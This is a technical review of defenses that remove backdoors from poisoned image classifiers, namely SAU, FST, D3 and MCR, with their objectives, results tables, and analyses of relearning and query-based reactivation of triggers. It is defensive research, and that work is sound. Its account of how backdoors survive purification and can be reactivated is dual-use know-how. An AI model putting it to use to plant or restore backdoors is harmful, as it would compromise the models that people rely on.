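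Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, argue that adversarial training wastes effort and accuracy on examples unrelated to the backdoor. They sort the current model's adversarial examples by how the original backdoored model classifies the same changed image:

- In a shared adversarial example, both models give the same wrong label.
- In the second type, the backdoored model gives the correct label.
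- In the third type, both models are wrong but give different labels.

If the trigger worked on an image in the backdoored model and still works in the current one, both models give the triggered image the attacker's label, so it must be a shared adversarial example. Training against the other two types does not remove the backdoor from such images.

### The bound

Wei and colleagues turn this observation into an inequality between three quantities, all computed on the defender's clean images outside the attacker's target class:

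- The backdoor risk R_bd is the share of images that the current model would give the attacker's label if they had the trigger. It is the attack success rate on these images.
- The adversarial risk R_adv is the share of images for which some change in S makes the current model wrong.
- The sub-adversarial risk R_sub lies between them. If the trigger worked on an image in the backdoored model, the image counts only if S contains a shared adversarial example for it. If the trigger didn't work, any adversarial example is enough.

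The result is

R_bd ≤ R_sub ≤ R_adv.

The proof assumes that the change the trigger makes to each clean image lies in S. R_sub then counts every image for which the trigger fools the current model. If the trigger also fooled the backdoored model, the triggered image is a shared adversarial example. If not, it is still an adversarial example for the current model, and R_sub counts those too. This gives the first inequality. The second holds because every image that R_sub counts has an adversarial example.

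Reducing R_sub to zero would therefore disable the trigger on these images, and is a weaker requirement than making the model resist every change in S. But a defender can't compute R_sub without knowing the target class and which images respond to the trigger. SAU instead treats every clean image as if the trigger had worked on it, and includes images from the target class. Assuming the trigger always works introduces an error of at most one minus the original attack success rate, or five percentage points for a backdoor that works 95% of the time. Including the target class matters little when it is a small share of the data. The quantity SAU reduces is thus close to an upper bound on the backdoor risk, but isn't strictly one.

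The inequality also describes only the current weights. R_bd could be zero now and close to one after a few steps of retuning.

### The two-level optimization

SAU starts with the current weights θ equal to the backdoored weights θ₀, then alternates between two steps for each batch of clean images.

1. **Inner search.** With both models fixed, SAU looks for the change ε in S that maximizes

   (λ₃/2)[CE(θ) + CE(θ₀)] − λ₄JS(θ, θ₀).

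CE is the cross-entropy loss of each model on the changed image, measured against the correct label, so the first part is large when both models are confidently wrong. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two models' predicted probabilities differ. Subtracting it favors changes that affect both models alike.

2. **Outer update.** With the changed images fixed, SAU adjusts θ to minimize the ordinary loss on clean images, weighted by λ₁, plus λ₂ times a penalty on the changed ones. If the backdoored model gives a changed image the wrong label ỹ, the penalty is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the current model gives to ỹ. If the backdoored model is right, the penalty is zero.

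In the experiments, λ₃ was 0.01 and the other three weights were 1. The inner search took five gradient steps and could change each pixel by at most 0.2.

At the start the two models are identical, so every adversarial example is shared and the divergence is zero for any change to the input. SAU therefore begins as an ordinary adversarial search. Non-shared examples appear only as the current model's predictions move away from the backdoored model's.

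### One shared and one unshared image

Suppose a classifier has three classes, dog, cat and ship, and the clean image is a photo of a dog. The table shows invented probabilities, in that order, for two changed versions of the photo.

| Changed photo | Backdoored model | Current model | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Second | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0 |

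Both models label the first photo a ship, so it is a shared adversarial example. The current model gives "ship" a probability of 0.70, so the penalty is −log(1 − 0.70), or 1.20. The second photo fools only the current model, which labels it a cat. SAU does nothing about this mistake, whereas adversarial training would try to correct it.

Suppose an update changes the current model's probabilities for the first photo to 0.25 for "dog", 0.45 for "cat" and 0.30 for "ship". The penalty falls to 0.36 and the example is no longer shared, although the model now misclassifies the dog as a cat. The penalty discourages only the answer "ship", so any push toward "dog" has to come from SAU's loss on clean images.

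The gradient also shrinks, because the derivative of the penalty with respect to the model's raw score for "ship" is p, which has dropped from 0.70 to 0.30. Path-aware minimization deals with shrinking gradients by computing them closer to the backdoored weights. SAU instead searches for new shared examples in every batch, which keeps the gradient from shrinking only while the search can find them.

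### Results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet

Wei and colleagues compared SAU with six other defenses on seven attacks, two of which this report has not yet described. The input-aware attack trains a network to make a different trigger for each image, and LF uses a smooth pattern as its trigger. The table gives attack success rates (%) for a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 5% and clean data equal to 5% of the training set. The last column is the share of triggered images that the model classified correctly after SAU.

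| Attack | No defense | ANP | I-BAU | SAU | Correct after SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 88.7 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 90.3 |
| Blended | 99.6 | 98.0 | 35.9 | 5.6 | 67.6 |
| Input-aware | 90.2 | 1.1 | 7.6 | 2.0 | 82.1 |
| LF | 98.0 | 97.0 | 34.6 | 2.6 | 78.9 |
| SIG | 97.1 | 92.4 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 55.0 |
| SSBA | 94.9 | 52.7 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 85.9 |
| WaNet | 85.5 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 88.3 |
| Average | 93.4 | 49.5 | 13.5 | 2.5 | 78.3 |

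The other four defenses left average success rates between 33% and 76%. Average clean accuracy was 92.8% before purification, 91.1% after SAU and 88.4% after I-BAU, so SAU did better than its closest competitor on both measures. ANP's results may partly reflect its settings, since Wei and colleagues used one fixed pruning threshold for every attack. ANP did far better against Blended in Min and colleagues' experiments.

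On Tiny ImageNet, at a poisoning rate of 10%, SAU reduced the attack success rates of BadNets, Blended, input-aware and LF to below 1%, while I-BAU left them between 56% and 98%. SAU lowered clean accuracy from about 56% to between 50% and 54% for these attacks. It failed against WaNet, which it had handled well on CIFAR-10.

Wei and colleagues blame the size of WaNet's trigger. On average, the warp changed the most affected pixel by 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.172 on CIFAR-10, while the search allowed changes of at most 0.2. The trigger was therefore usually outside the set S of allowed perturbations on Tiny ImageNet, which violates the assumption behind the bound.

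This explanation is incomplete, because SAU often works when the assumption is false. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the white square of BadNets changes dark pixels by far more than 0.2, yet SAU easily removed the backdoor. Wei and colleagues also halved the limit to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, which put the typical WaNet trigger outside S. WaNet still succeeded only 3.1% of the time, and the average over all seven attacks barely changed. Evidently the changes SAU finds don't need to include the trigger, as long as they affect the network in a similar way.

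Trigger size does not explain every failure either, since some failures depended on the poisoning rate, which should have little effect on trigger size. On Tiny ImageNet, LF succeeded 44% of the time after SAU at a poisoning rate of 5%, but only 1% of the time at 10%. On CIFAR-10 with VGG19, SIG succeeded 73% of the time at 5% and 0.1% of the time at 10%.

To separate the contributions of the two steps, Wei and colleagues ran an ablation on Tiny ImageNet, replacing the inner search, the outer update or both with the corresponding step from adversarial training. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then attack success rate, in percent, averaged over five runs.

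| Inner search | Outer update | BadNets | Blended | LF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Disagreement | 50.6, 0.3 | 51.5, 0.0 | 51.3, 0.7 |
| Shared | Correct labels | 37.2, 0.3 | 38.4, 1.8 | 36.7, 0.2 |
| Ordinary | Disagreement | 53.1, 28.6 | 53.2, 69.2 | 52.6, 68.7 |
| Ordinary | Correct labels | 46.7, 2.5 | 46.4, 38.0 | 46.7, 13.7 |

With the disagreement penalty, only the search for shared examples removed the backdoor. Requiring correct labels on those examples worked about as well against the trigger but lowered clean accuracy by another 13 to 15 points. SAU therefore keeps much of its accuracy because it requires only disagreement.

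### Accuracy and wrong labels

SAU does not reliably preserve clean accuracy. When Peng and colleagues ran it on a CIFAR-10 model with BadNets at a poisoning rate of 1%, clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 65.4%. The attack success rate fell to 2.1%, but the model was of little use because it misclassified about a third of clean images. They attribute the drop in accuracy to SAU's aggressive unlearning.

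On CIFAR-10 this was an outlier. In the other 15 settings in their main comparison, clean accuracy after SAU was between 89% and 92%, including several with the same or a lower poisoning rate. An unstable training run may explain the result better than a general weakness at low poisoning rates.

Clean accuracy fell more consistently on ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with a hundred classes. SAU reduced it by 8 to 17 percentage points in 14 of 16 settings. In the other two, the backdoored model started with unusually low accuracy. I-BAU caused similar drops, so adversarial methods in general may have this effect.

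Accuracy after SAU also depends on the amount of clean data. In one of Wei and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it was between 83% and 89% with 500 clean images, but only between 67% and 74% with 50.

Asking only for disagreement has a second drawback, which the attack success rate does not measure. A triggered image that no longer receives the attacker's label may still receive another wrong one. After SAU on the VGG19 network at a poisoning rate of 10%, BadNets succeeded 0.1% of the time, but the model classified only 33% of triggered images correctly, compared with 87% of clean ones. The BadNets trigger is a small patch in the corner that covers almost nothing that identifies the object, so a network that ignored it should lose very little accuracy. The trigger must still have had a large effect on this model's predictions, even though it almost never produced the attacker's label.

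*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern across 288 combinations of attack, network, dataset and poisoning rate. With 100 clean images per class, the median attack success rate was 2.3% after SAU and 3.3% after FT-SAM. Median accuracy on triggered images, as a fraction of the model's original clean accuracy, was 63% for SAU and 85% for FT-SAM. FT-SAM was much better at restoring the correct labels, even though it never trains on adversarial images.

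### Does SAU leave the backdoor-connected path?

No one seems to have published an interpolation curve for SAU. Wei et al. and Dunnett et al. don't plot one, and Min et al. plot curves for other defenses. Peng et al. plot error along paths through weight space, but for their own method and an earlier one. So we don't know where the trigger starts working again on the line from SAU's purified weights to the backdoored weights.

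The objective gives no strong reason to expect the backdoor to return late. On each changed image, it rewards the current model for scoring the backdoored model's wrong label well below its own highest score, but a small change in weights may still close a large gap in scores. Let m be the gap that keeps a triggered image from receiving the attacker's label, and suppose moving through weight space reduces it by at most K per unit of distance. Restoring the backdoor on that image then requires moving at least m/K. If m = 4, this minimum distance is 2 when K = 2 but only 0.1 when K = 40. SAU increases m but does not limit K.

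As with FST, the important change may be confined to the end of the network, because SAU has no term to make the early layers stop responding to the trigger. The many wrong labels on triggered images are consistent with this, but they could also come from new errors that SAU introduced.

Comparing predictions does have one advantage over measuring distance. Reordering the neurons could satisfy a defense that rewards only distance, but it would not satisfy SAU, because the original and reordered models would still agree on every image.

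The limited evidence on relearning is discouraging. In the 2026 retuning tests by Zhu and colleagues, SAU's models relearned backdoors easily despite SAU's relatively low backdoor existence coefficient. A curve for SAU and the length of the line would show whether those models had stayed close to the backdoored weights or moved away from them. If they had moved away, that would be a serious problem for the path explanation.

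### Reactivation without retraining

SAU does better when the attacker can't change the weights. Dunnett and colleagues tested purified models with a version of the reactivation attack that Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024. The attacker can send the purified model any number of images and uses the probabilities it returns to adjust each triggered image until the model gives the attacker's label again.

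The models classified German traffic signs, and the defenses had 100 clean images per class. BPP, one of the five attacks, triggers the backdoor by reducing the number of colors in an image. The table gives attack success rates (%) after reactivation.

| Attack | SAU, ResNet | FT-SAM, ResNet | SAU, MobileNet | FT-SAM, MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.4 | 58.5 | 44.1 | 58.0 |
| BPP | 41.6 | 43.8 | 26.5 | 44.1 |
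| Input-aware | 22.8 | 73.9 | 22.9 | 51.0 |
| SSBA | 70.7 | 84.3 | 67.3 | 94.5 |
| WaNet | 63.9 | 49.9 | 43.2 | 52.8 |

SAU had the lower rate in nine of the ten comparisons, averaging 40%, compared with 61% for FT-SAM. Its best result was against BadNets on ResNet, where reactivation failed almost completely. The same attack succeeded 44% of the time on MobileNet, so protection against even a single trigger depends heavily on the network.

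Dunnett and colleagues' own pruning defense averaged 60%, about the same as FT-SAM. Like SAU, it searches for changes that mislead two versions of a network in the same way, but it prunes channels instead of fine-tuning the weights. So this search alone doesn't explain SAU's resistance.

The advantage disappears when any wrong label counts as a failure. Accuracy on the reactivated images, as a fraction of the original clean accuracy, averaged about 33% for SAU and 35% for FT-SAM. SAU's models often predicted a wrong label other than the attacker's, as we might expect from training that rewards disagreement without requiring the right answer.

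SAU's lower reactivation rate may also have little to do with the backdoor. SAU trains on deliberately changed images, so its models may resist small image changes of any kind, and the test had no clean model for comparison. Applying SAU to a clean model and attacking it in the same way would show how much of the protection is general. Resistance to changes in the image is also weak evidence of resistance to changes in the weights. Defenses that push the weights away from their backdoored values try to achieve that second kind of resistance directly.

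## Pushing the weights away: feature shift tuning and distance-driven detoxification

Feature shift tuning (FST) and distance-driven detoxification (D3) fine-tune a backdoored model on clean images and reward it for moving away from its old weights. In almost every standard test, both stop the trigger from working. However, on ResNet-18 and its variants, both reward distance only in the final layer, and models purified with FST relearn the backdoor quickly. No one seems to have tested whether models purified with D3 also relearn it quickly.

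### Why heavier poisoning can be easier to remove

The final layer of an image classifier is a matrix w with one row of weights for each class. The rest of the network, the feature extractor, turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Each row of w combines the features into a score for one class.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, found that retraining only the final layer works against heavily poisoned models but not lightly poisoned ones. With BadNets, Blended and SSBA backdoors in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this retraining brought the attack success rate below 5% when the poisoning rate was 10% or more. At a 1% poisoning rate, BadNets still succeeded 100% of the time and Blended 99%.

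They base their explanation on two-dimensional plots of features from models with a Blended backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 10%, triggered images formed a separate cluster, so the final layer could give them different labels without affecting clean images. At 1%, triggered images were mixed in with clean images of the attacker's target class. Retraining the final layer can't separate images whose features are nearly the same, so the feature extractor has to change.

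Two simple methods supported this explanation. Across eight settings with poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1%, ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network left an average attack success rate of 74%. Resetting the final layer to random weights before fine-tuning reduced this to 53%. Freezing the reset layer, so that only the extractor could learn, reduced it to 15%. A frozen random layer can't adapt to the old features, which probably forces the extractor to change more. But freezing the layer lowered clean accuracy from 93.6% to 91.8%.

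### The FST penalty

FST resets the final layer, lets the whole network learn, and adds a penalty for similarity to the old layer. It minimizes

L + α⟨w, w₀⟩, with ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖,

where L is the classification loss on clean images, w₀ is the old final layer, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The inner product ⟨w, w₀⟩ multiplies each new weight by the corresponding old one and adds up the results. It is large and positive when the two layers are similar, and negative when they point in opposite directions.

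Without the constraint, the network could make the penalty as negative as it liked by setting w to −w₀ and multiplying it by ever larger numbers. FST prevents this by rescaling w to its original norm after every step. If C is this norm, then

‖w − w₀‖² = 2C² − 2⟨w, w₀⟩.

Reducing the inner product is therefore the same as increasing the distance between the two layers. This distance can't exceed 2C, which it reaches when w = −w₀.

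The penalty doesn't include the extractor's weights, so it affects them only through the classification loss. Once the final layer has changed, the old features no longer give the right scores, and the extractor has to produce features that suit the new layer.

Min and colleagues tested FST in 19 settings on CIFAR-10, where it reduced the average attack success rate to 0.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.1% to 93.1%. This took ten epochs and clean data equal to 2% of the training set. The average attack success rate was 0.4% on German traffic signs and 0.2% on Tiny-ImageNet, but clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet fell from 85.2% to 79.7%. On CIFAR-10, FST also cut the success rate of Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to keep triggered and clean images mixed in feature space, from 83% to 1.4%.

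When the researchers raised the penalty's weight, α, from 0 to 0.1, the success rates of the BadNets and Blended attacks quickly fell below 5%.

VGG19-BN's classifier has more than one linear layer. Applying FST to only the last one failed to remove the backdoor, but applying it to the whole classifier worked. The other linear layers may have adapted to the new last layer, leaving little need for the extractor to change.

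### Extending the line past the fine-tuned model

The starting point for D3 was a study of the straight line from a backdoored model to the same model after ordinary fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues extended this line to twice its length:

θ(t) = θ₀ + t(θ₁ − θ₀), with t from 0 to 2,

where θ₀ is the backdoored model and θ₁ the fine-tuned one. The networks beyond t = 1 need no further training, because each weight simply continues to change in the same direction and proportion. To rule out a shortage of data as the reason for failure, the researchers fine-tuned on all the clean images available to them.

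They tested BadNets, WaNet, SSBA and the input-aware attack on PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18. For all but BadNets, the loss on clean images fell between t = 0 and t = 1, while the backdoor loss stayed low, so the trigger still worked. Beyond t = 1, the backdoor loss rose substantially and the attack success rate fell, with little effect on clean loss, which means fine-tuning had moved these models in a useful direction but not far enough.

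The small effect on clean images is expected if the clean loss along the line is a parabola with its lowest point at t = 1. The loss at t = 2 then equals the loss at t = 0, where the model already classified clean images well.

Wei and colleagues use the term "backdoor region" for the area around the original weights where the backdoor loss stays low. They describe ordinary fine-tuning as trapped in this region, but their main comparison shows that it sometimes leaves. Fine-tuning on clean data equal to only 5% of the training set reduced the input-aware attack's success rate to 1.7% and WaNet's to 17%. Whether fine-tuning leaves the region must therefore depend on training settings as well as the attack.

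### How D3 rewards distance

D3 tries to move the weights as far as possible from their backdoored values while keeping the clean loss below a threshold ε. Enforcing that limit exactly would be difficult, so Wei and colleagues turned it into a penalty. D3 minimizes

−‖w − w₀‖ + λ max(0, L − ε), with ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖.

Here w stands for the weights included in the distance. The main experiments used λ = 10 and ε = 0.1. A loss of 0.1 on an image means the model gives the correct label a probability of about 90%. D3 trades accuracy against distance when the loss is above 0.1, and otherwise only the distance matters.

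The researchers measure distance in the linear layers. The only linear layer that Wei and colleagues list for PreAct-ResNet18 in their supplement is the final one, a 512 × 10 matrix with 5,120 of the network's about 11 million weights. The extractor can also change during training, but D3 does not directly reward those changes.

The fixed norm prevents D3 from gaining distance just by scaling up the final layer, which would leave the order of the class scores essentially unchanged. It still allows other superficial changes, such as adding the same vector to all ten rows of w, which shifts every class score by the same amount and leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Suppose the ten rows of w₀ add up to zero. A network could halve w₀, add a shared vector large enough to restore the norm, and double all its features. Its probabilities would be the same as before, but its final layer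 would be at distance C from w₀, half the maximum.

Training is unlikely to find this loophole, because neither the classification loss nor the distance reward creates a shared vector if none exists already.

With the norm fixed, D3 and FST both push the final layer directly away from its old values, although with different strengths. Wei and colleagues describe FST as a special case of their framework in which ε is zero and the distance is the negative inner product. In that case, α corresponds to 1/λ. They don't mention that FST starts from a random final layer, while D3 starts from the old one.

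### Results for D3

The table compares D3 with ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, for PreAct-ResNet18 at a poisoning rate of 10%. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | ASR, no defense | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, D3 | Clean accuracy, fine-tuning | Clean accuracy, D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 90.0 | 90.8 |
| Blended | 99.9 | 96.1 | 0.2 | 92.8 | 92.3 |
| WaNet | 89.7 | 17.1 | 0.0 | 93.5 | 93.3 |
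| LF | 99.3 | 78.4 | 1.3 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| Input-aware | 98.3 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 93.1 | 93.0 |
| SIG | 98.3 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 90.8 | 90.0 |
| SSBA | 97.9 | 74.8 | 0.8 | 92.1 | 91.9 |
| Average | 96.9 | 38.9 | 0.5 | 92.1 | 91.9 |

D3 removed the three backdoors that had largely survived fine-tuning, and lost almost no accuracy by comparison. Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) was nearly as effective, with an average attack success rate of 1.0%, but its clean accuracy was two points lower than D3's. D3's average attack success rate was 0.1% on German traffic signs and 3.0% with VGG19-BN on CIFAR-10, where its worst result was 6.3% against the Blended attack.

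Wei and colleagues also varied λ, which sets the importance of low clean loss relative to distance in D3. The averages below cover BadNets, Blended and WaNet.

| λ | Average clean accuracy (%) | Average ASR (%) | Blended ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 92.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 92.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 92.4 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 40 | 92.5 | 9.4 | 23.4 |

Raising λ from 10 to 40 improved accuracy by less than half a point but let the Blended attack succeed almost a quarter of the time. Nothing else in the method changed, so this is fairly good evidence that the distance reward makes the method work. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had reported how far the weights moved at each λ.

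A defender can measure clean accuracy but not the attack success rate, and so would be tempted to choose a λ that is too high. The defender could not tell from clean accuracy that the Blended attack had begun to work again.

The threshold ε mattered less. Even at ε = 0, where D3 minimizes the clean loss throughout training, the average attack success rate was only 0.8%.

### Does distance have to raise the backdoor loss?

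To explain why moving further helps, Wei and colleagues rely on the curvature approximation described earlier, which assumes that the backdoored weights are a local minimum of the backdoor loss, with Hessian H. If v = θ₁ − θ₀, the rise in that loss along the line is approximately

½t²vᵀHv.

At a local minimum, H is positive semidefinite, so vᵀHv is never negative. Wei and colleagues conclude that the backdoor loss grows roughly with the square of t, but this follows only if vᵀHv is positive. A positive semidefinite matrix can have directions v for which vᵀHv is zero, and along these the approximation predicts no rise in the loss for any t.

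Such directions are common in neural networks. In the earlier example of a network with two weights, a and b, the loss stayed at zero along the whole curve ab = 1. Fine-tuning on clean images, which never contain the trigger, could also move the weights in a direction that hardly affects the network's response to it. Distance alone therefore can't guarantee that a backdoor stops working.

The quadratic curve also fits the measurements poorly. It predicts that a quarter of the rise reached by t = 2 has happened by t = 1, but the researchers describe the backdoor loss as flat up to that point.

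The behavior of cross-entropy loss explains this better. Suppose a triggered image has only two plausible labels, and the attacker's label leads the correct one by 8 points at t = 0. If the lead shrinks steadily by 5 points per unit of t, the backdoor loss is 0.0003 at t = 0, 0.05 at t = 1 and 2.1 at t = 2. A quadratic curve through the first two values would reach only 0.2 at t = 2. The trigger stops working at t = 1.6, when the lead disappears.

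In this example, the lead shrinks steadily along the line, but the loss barely changes until the lead is nearly gone. Fine-tuning may therefore have made progress even if the backdoor loss stays flat up to t = 1. A flat loss also doesn't show that moving further in another direction would help, since that direction may not affect the lead.

The assumption of a local minimum is doubtful. Training on poisoned data minimizes the clean and backdoor losses together, so when training ends, their gradients may cancel out without each being zero. This is probably a small problem for a network that fits both clean and backdoored images almost perfectly.

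### Inside the backdoor region, or just outside it

Ordinary fine-tuning often ends with the trigger still working. The five defenses in the 2024 interpolation study by Min and colleagues disabled the trigger but usually left it easy to relearn.

Both studies use the same scale for t, with the backdoored model at 0 and the tuned model at 1. When ordinary fine-tuning fails, the trigger stops working beyond t = 1, if at all, while for the five defenses it stops before t = 1.

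D3 clearly moves models out of the backdoor region, but its low attack success rates don't show whether it moves them a safe distance beyond it.

### Can distance in the last layer be enough?

FST's retuning results show that pushing the last layer away doesn't reliably prevent relearning. A simple calculation shows why a large distance in this layer may give little protection.

Suppose the trigger still makes the extractor shift an image's features by 10 units in a particular direction, and clean images have almost no component in that direction. The new final layer ignores the shift, so the attacker's label trails by 5 points. Retuning can close this gap by adding just 0.5 in that direction to the row of weights for the attacker's class. If the layer's norm C is 4 and the defense moved the layer by 5, this change is only a tenth as large as the defense's, and the rest of the new layer can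 stay as it is.

If the extractor no longer responded to the trigger, no change to the final layer could restore the backdoor. Resistance to relearning therefore depends largely on how much the extractor has changed, and FST and D3 encourage this change only indirectly.

Min and colleagues report from feature plots that FST makes triggered images easy to separate from clean images of the target class. This separation helps the final layer stop giving triggered images the attacker's label. But if those images still share a distinctive feature, the same separation would make it easy for the final layer to link them to that label again.

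The corresponding plot for D3 looks more promising. Wei and colleagues found that after D3 purified a BadNets model, triggered images returned to the clusters of their original classes. But a small shift shared by all the triggered images could easily be invisible in a two-dimensional plot, and the plot covers only one attack.

D3 also did better than FST in the experiment with backdoors trained into flat minima. For the flattest Blended backdoor, the attack success rate was 12.6% after FST and 2.7% after D3. This suggests that D3 is better at moving a model out of a wide backdoor region, but again the researchers measured success rates only immediately after purification.

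Neither the D3 paper nor its supplement includes a retuning test. The 2026 retuning experiments by Zhu and colleagues covered several other defenses, including path-aware minimization and SAU, but not D3 or FST. Since D3 pushes the final layer in the same direction as FST, its models may not resist relearning.

One of Wei and colleagues' experiments would be a good basis for a test. They applied D3 to ten layers of PreAct-ResNet18, one at a time, from the first convolution to the final linear layer. They report that it countered the backdoor in every case. Accuracy held up best with the last three layers and worst with those in the middle.

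Retuning these ten models would show whether distance in an early layer protects better than distance in the last one. Retuning only the final layer, with the extractor frozen, would also help. If the backdoor came back quickly, the extractor must still make the trigger easy to recognize.

Measuring distance over the whole network might do more to prevent relearning. In the unlearning experiments of Siddiqui and colleagues, the distance between the original and unlearned weights predicted resistance to relearning more reliably. But *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies unlearning in language models, argues for concentrating distance in the weights that matter most for the material to be forgotten and avoiding those that matter for everything else. This is harder with a backdoor, because the defender has no triggered images to help find the relevant weights. Wei and colleagues leave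 the search for backdoor-related weights to future work.

They restricted the distance to a few layers because rewarding it throughout the network could destroy knowledge that the defender has no data to restore, even if it made a backdoor harder to relearn. Ordinary fine-tuning preserves much of what a model learned from its full training set by staying close to the original weights. When the weights move far away, they are constrained only by the defender's small clean dataset, and the model may fit those images at the expense of all others.

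## Purifying along a curve: mode connectivity repair and weight symmetry

Two defenses purify a model by training a curve through weight space and keeping one of the networks on it. Mode connectivity repair (MCR) uses clean images to train a curve between two backdoored models. It worked well when the two models came from separate training runs, but it often fails when the defender has only one backdoored model and uses a fine-tuned copy as the other end. Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC) first reorders the copy's neurons, which changes its weights a great deal but not its predictions. TSC disables far more backdoors than MCR but loses some clean accuracy. There seems to be no published test of whether models purified with TSC relearn the backdoor.

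### Mode connectivity repair

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, proposed MCR for a user who has two possibly backdoored models and a little clean data. It joins their weights, w₁ and w₂, with a quadratic Bézier curve:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂, with t from 0 to 1.

The control point θ is a third full set of weights, and the curve bends toward it. Training changes only θ and leaves the endpoints fixed. MCR trains θ the way Garipov and colleagues trained the bend in their curves between clean networks, but with a small set of clean images instead of the full training data.

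In the main experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained both end models on the same poisoned data, with a white block in the lower right corner of 10% of the images. On the curve between two VGG networks for CIFAR-10, the trigger failed almost everywhere from t = 0.1 to t = 0.9. Clean accuracy tends to be lowest near the middle of such curves, so the researchers usually chose a network close to one end. At t = 0.1, the network's weights are 81% w₁, 18% θ and 1% w₂.

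The table compares MCR with ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then attack success rate, in percent. MCR used t = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and t = 0.2 on SVHN.

| Clean images | CIFAR-10, MCR | CIFAR-10, fine-tuning | SVHN, MCR | SVHN, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 88, 1.1 | 84, 1.5 | 96, 2.5 | 96, 14 |
| 1,000 | 83, 0.8 | 82, 0.9 | 94, 3.0 | 94, 7 |
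| 250 | 77, 3.3 | 74, 1.9 | 89, 4.3 | 89, 63 |
| 50 | 63, 2.5 | 46, 2.8 | 82, 16 | 76, 60 |

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning already disabled this backdoor, so MCR's advantage was in clean accuracy. On SVHN, MCR was much better than fine-tuning at disabling the trigger.

Zhao and colleagues offer evidence about why this works. They added random noise to a backdoored model 1,000 times, and the noisy networks generally had low clean accuracy and a high attack success rate, so a defender would not find a good network on the curve by chance. They also compared how the loss responds to small changes in an image. In this respect, networks on the curve resembled the end models more closely on clean images than on triggered ones.

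These observations don't explain how the repaired networks lost the backdoor. They probably lost it because mixing the weights of two separately trained networks damages both their ordinary classification and their response to the trigger, and training on clean images then repairs only the classification. If so, MCR needs endpoint networks that differ enough for mixing to cause this damage.

### When the other end is a fine-tuned copy

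Most defenders have only one backdoored model, so Zhao and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a copy on clean images and connecting it to the original with a curve. In their test, fine-tuning had already disabled the backdoor in the copy, so one end of the curve was a purified model. With 250 images, the trigger had stopped working by t = 0.25, but clean accuracy there was lower than in the fine-tuned copy, so a defender could have just used the copy.

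Backdoors that survive fine-tuning are harder for MCR to remove. Peng and colleagues tested this one-model form of MCR, with t = 0.4, on a CIFAR-10 model with a Blended backdoor at a 5% poisoning rate. The attack success rate fell from 99.6% to 99.0%. In their plot for an SSBA backdoor, the backdoor loss around the curve stayed low all the way from the original model to the copy.

The formula shows why similar ends are a problem. If both ends have the same weights w, the curve becomes

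φ(t) = w + 2t(1 − t)(θ − w).

This curve is a straight line from w halfway to θ and back, so training θ on clean images is close to ordinary fine-tuning. Using a second endpoint that differs only slightly from w changes little. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) reports experiments with two identical backdoored endpoints and with one of them replaced by a fine-tuned copy, and the replacement did not improve MCR.

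MCR's results in this form resemble those of fine-tuning. At a poisoning rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rates of BadNets, WaNet and SIG to 2% or less, but left Blended, SSBA and LF between 88% and 98%. The last three were also the attacks that survived ordinary fine-tuning in the tests by Wei and colleagues. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (2022) similarly suggests that MCR fails against another kind of backdoor probably because it includes a fine-tuning stage.

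A backdoor can also survive on a curve between separately trained networks. *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* (2022) tested a curve between two backdoored trackers, networks that follow an object through a video, trained from different random weights. At t = 0.5, precision was 82% to 84% on ordinary videos and 17% to 26% under attack. The task and the attack differ from those in image classification.

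### Two neurons in a different order

A defender with one model can create a very different second end without training another network, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Consider a network with one input x and two hidden neurons. The function relu(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. If the network computes

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x),

then f(x) = x for every input. Its input weights are (1, −1) and its output weights are also (1, −1).

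Swapping the neurons changes both pairs of weights to (−1, 1). The network now computes −relu(−x) + relu(x), which is the same function. But averaging the two settings gives (0, 0) in both layers, so the averaged network outputs zero for every x.

At position t on the straight line between the two settings, the network outputs (1 − 2t)²x. The networks at both ends therefore output x. Between them, the output falls to x/4 at t = 0.25 and to zero at t = 0.5, where the network is useless, and then recovers.

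With only two neurons, no curve can avoid this problem completely. The first neuron's input weight must pass through zero on its way from 1 to −1. At that point the neuron doesn't respond to its input, and the other one can respond to positive inputs or to negative inputs but not both. Low-loss curves are easier to find in a larger network partly because other neurons can compensate during such a change.

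*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that the solutions of two-layer linear networks with invertible weights form two separate pieces, and that some reorderings of the hidden neurons move a network from one piece to the other.

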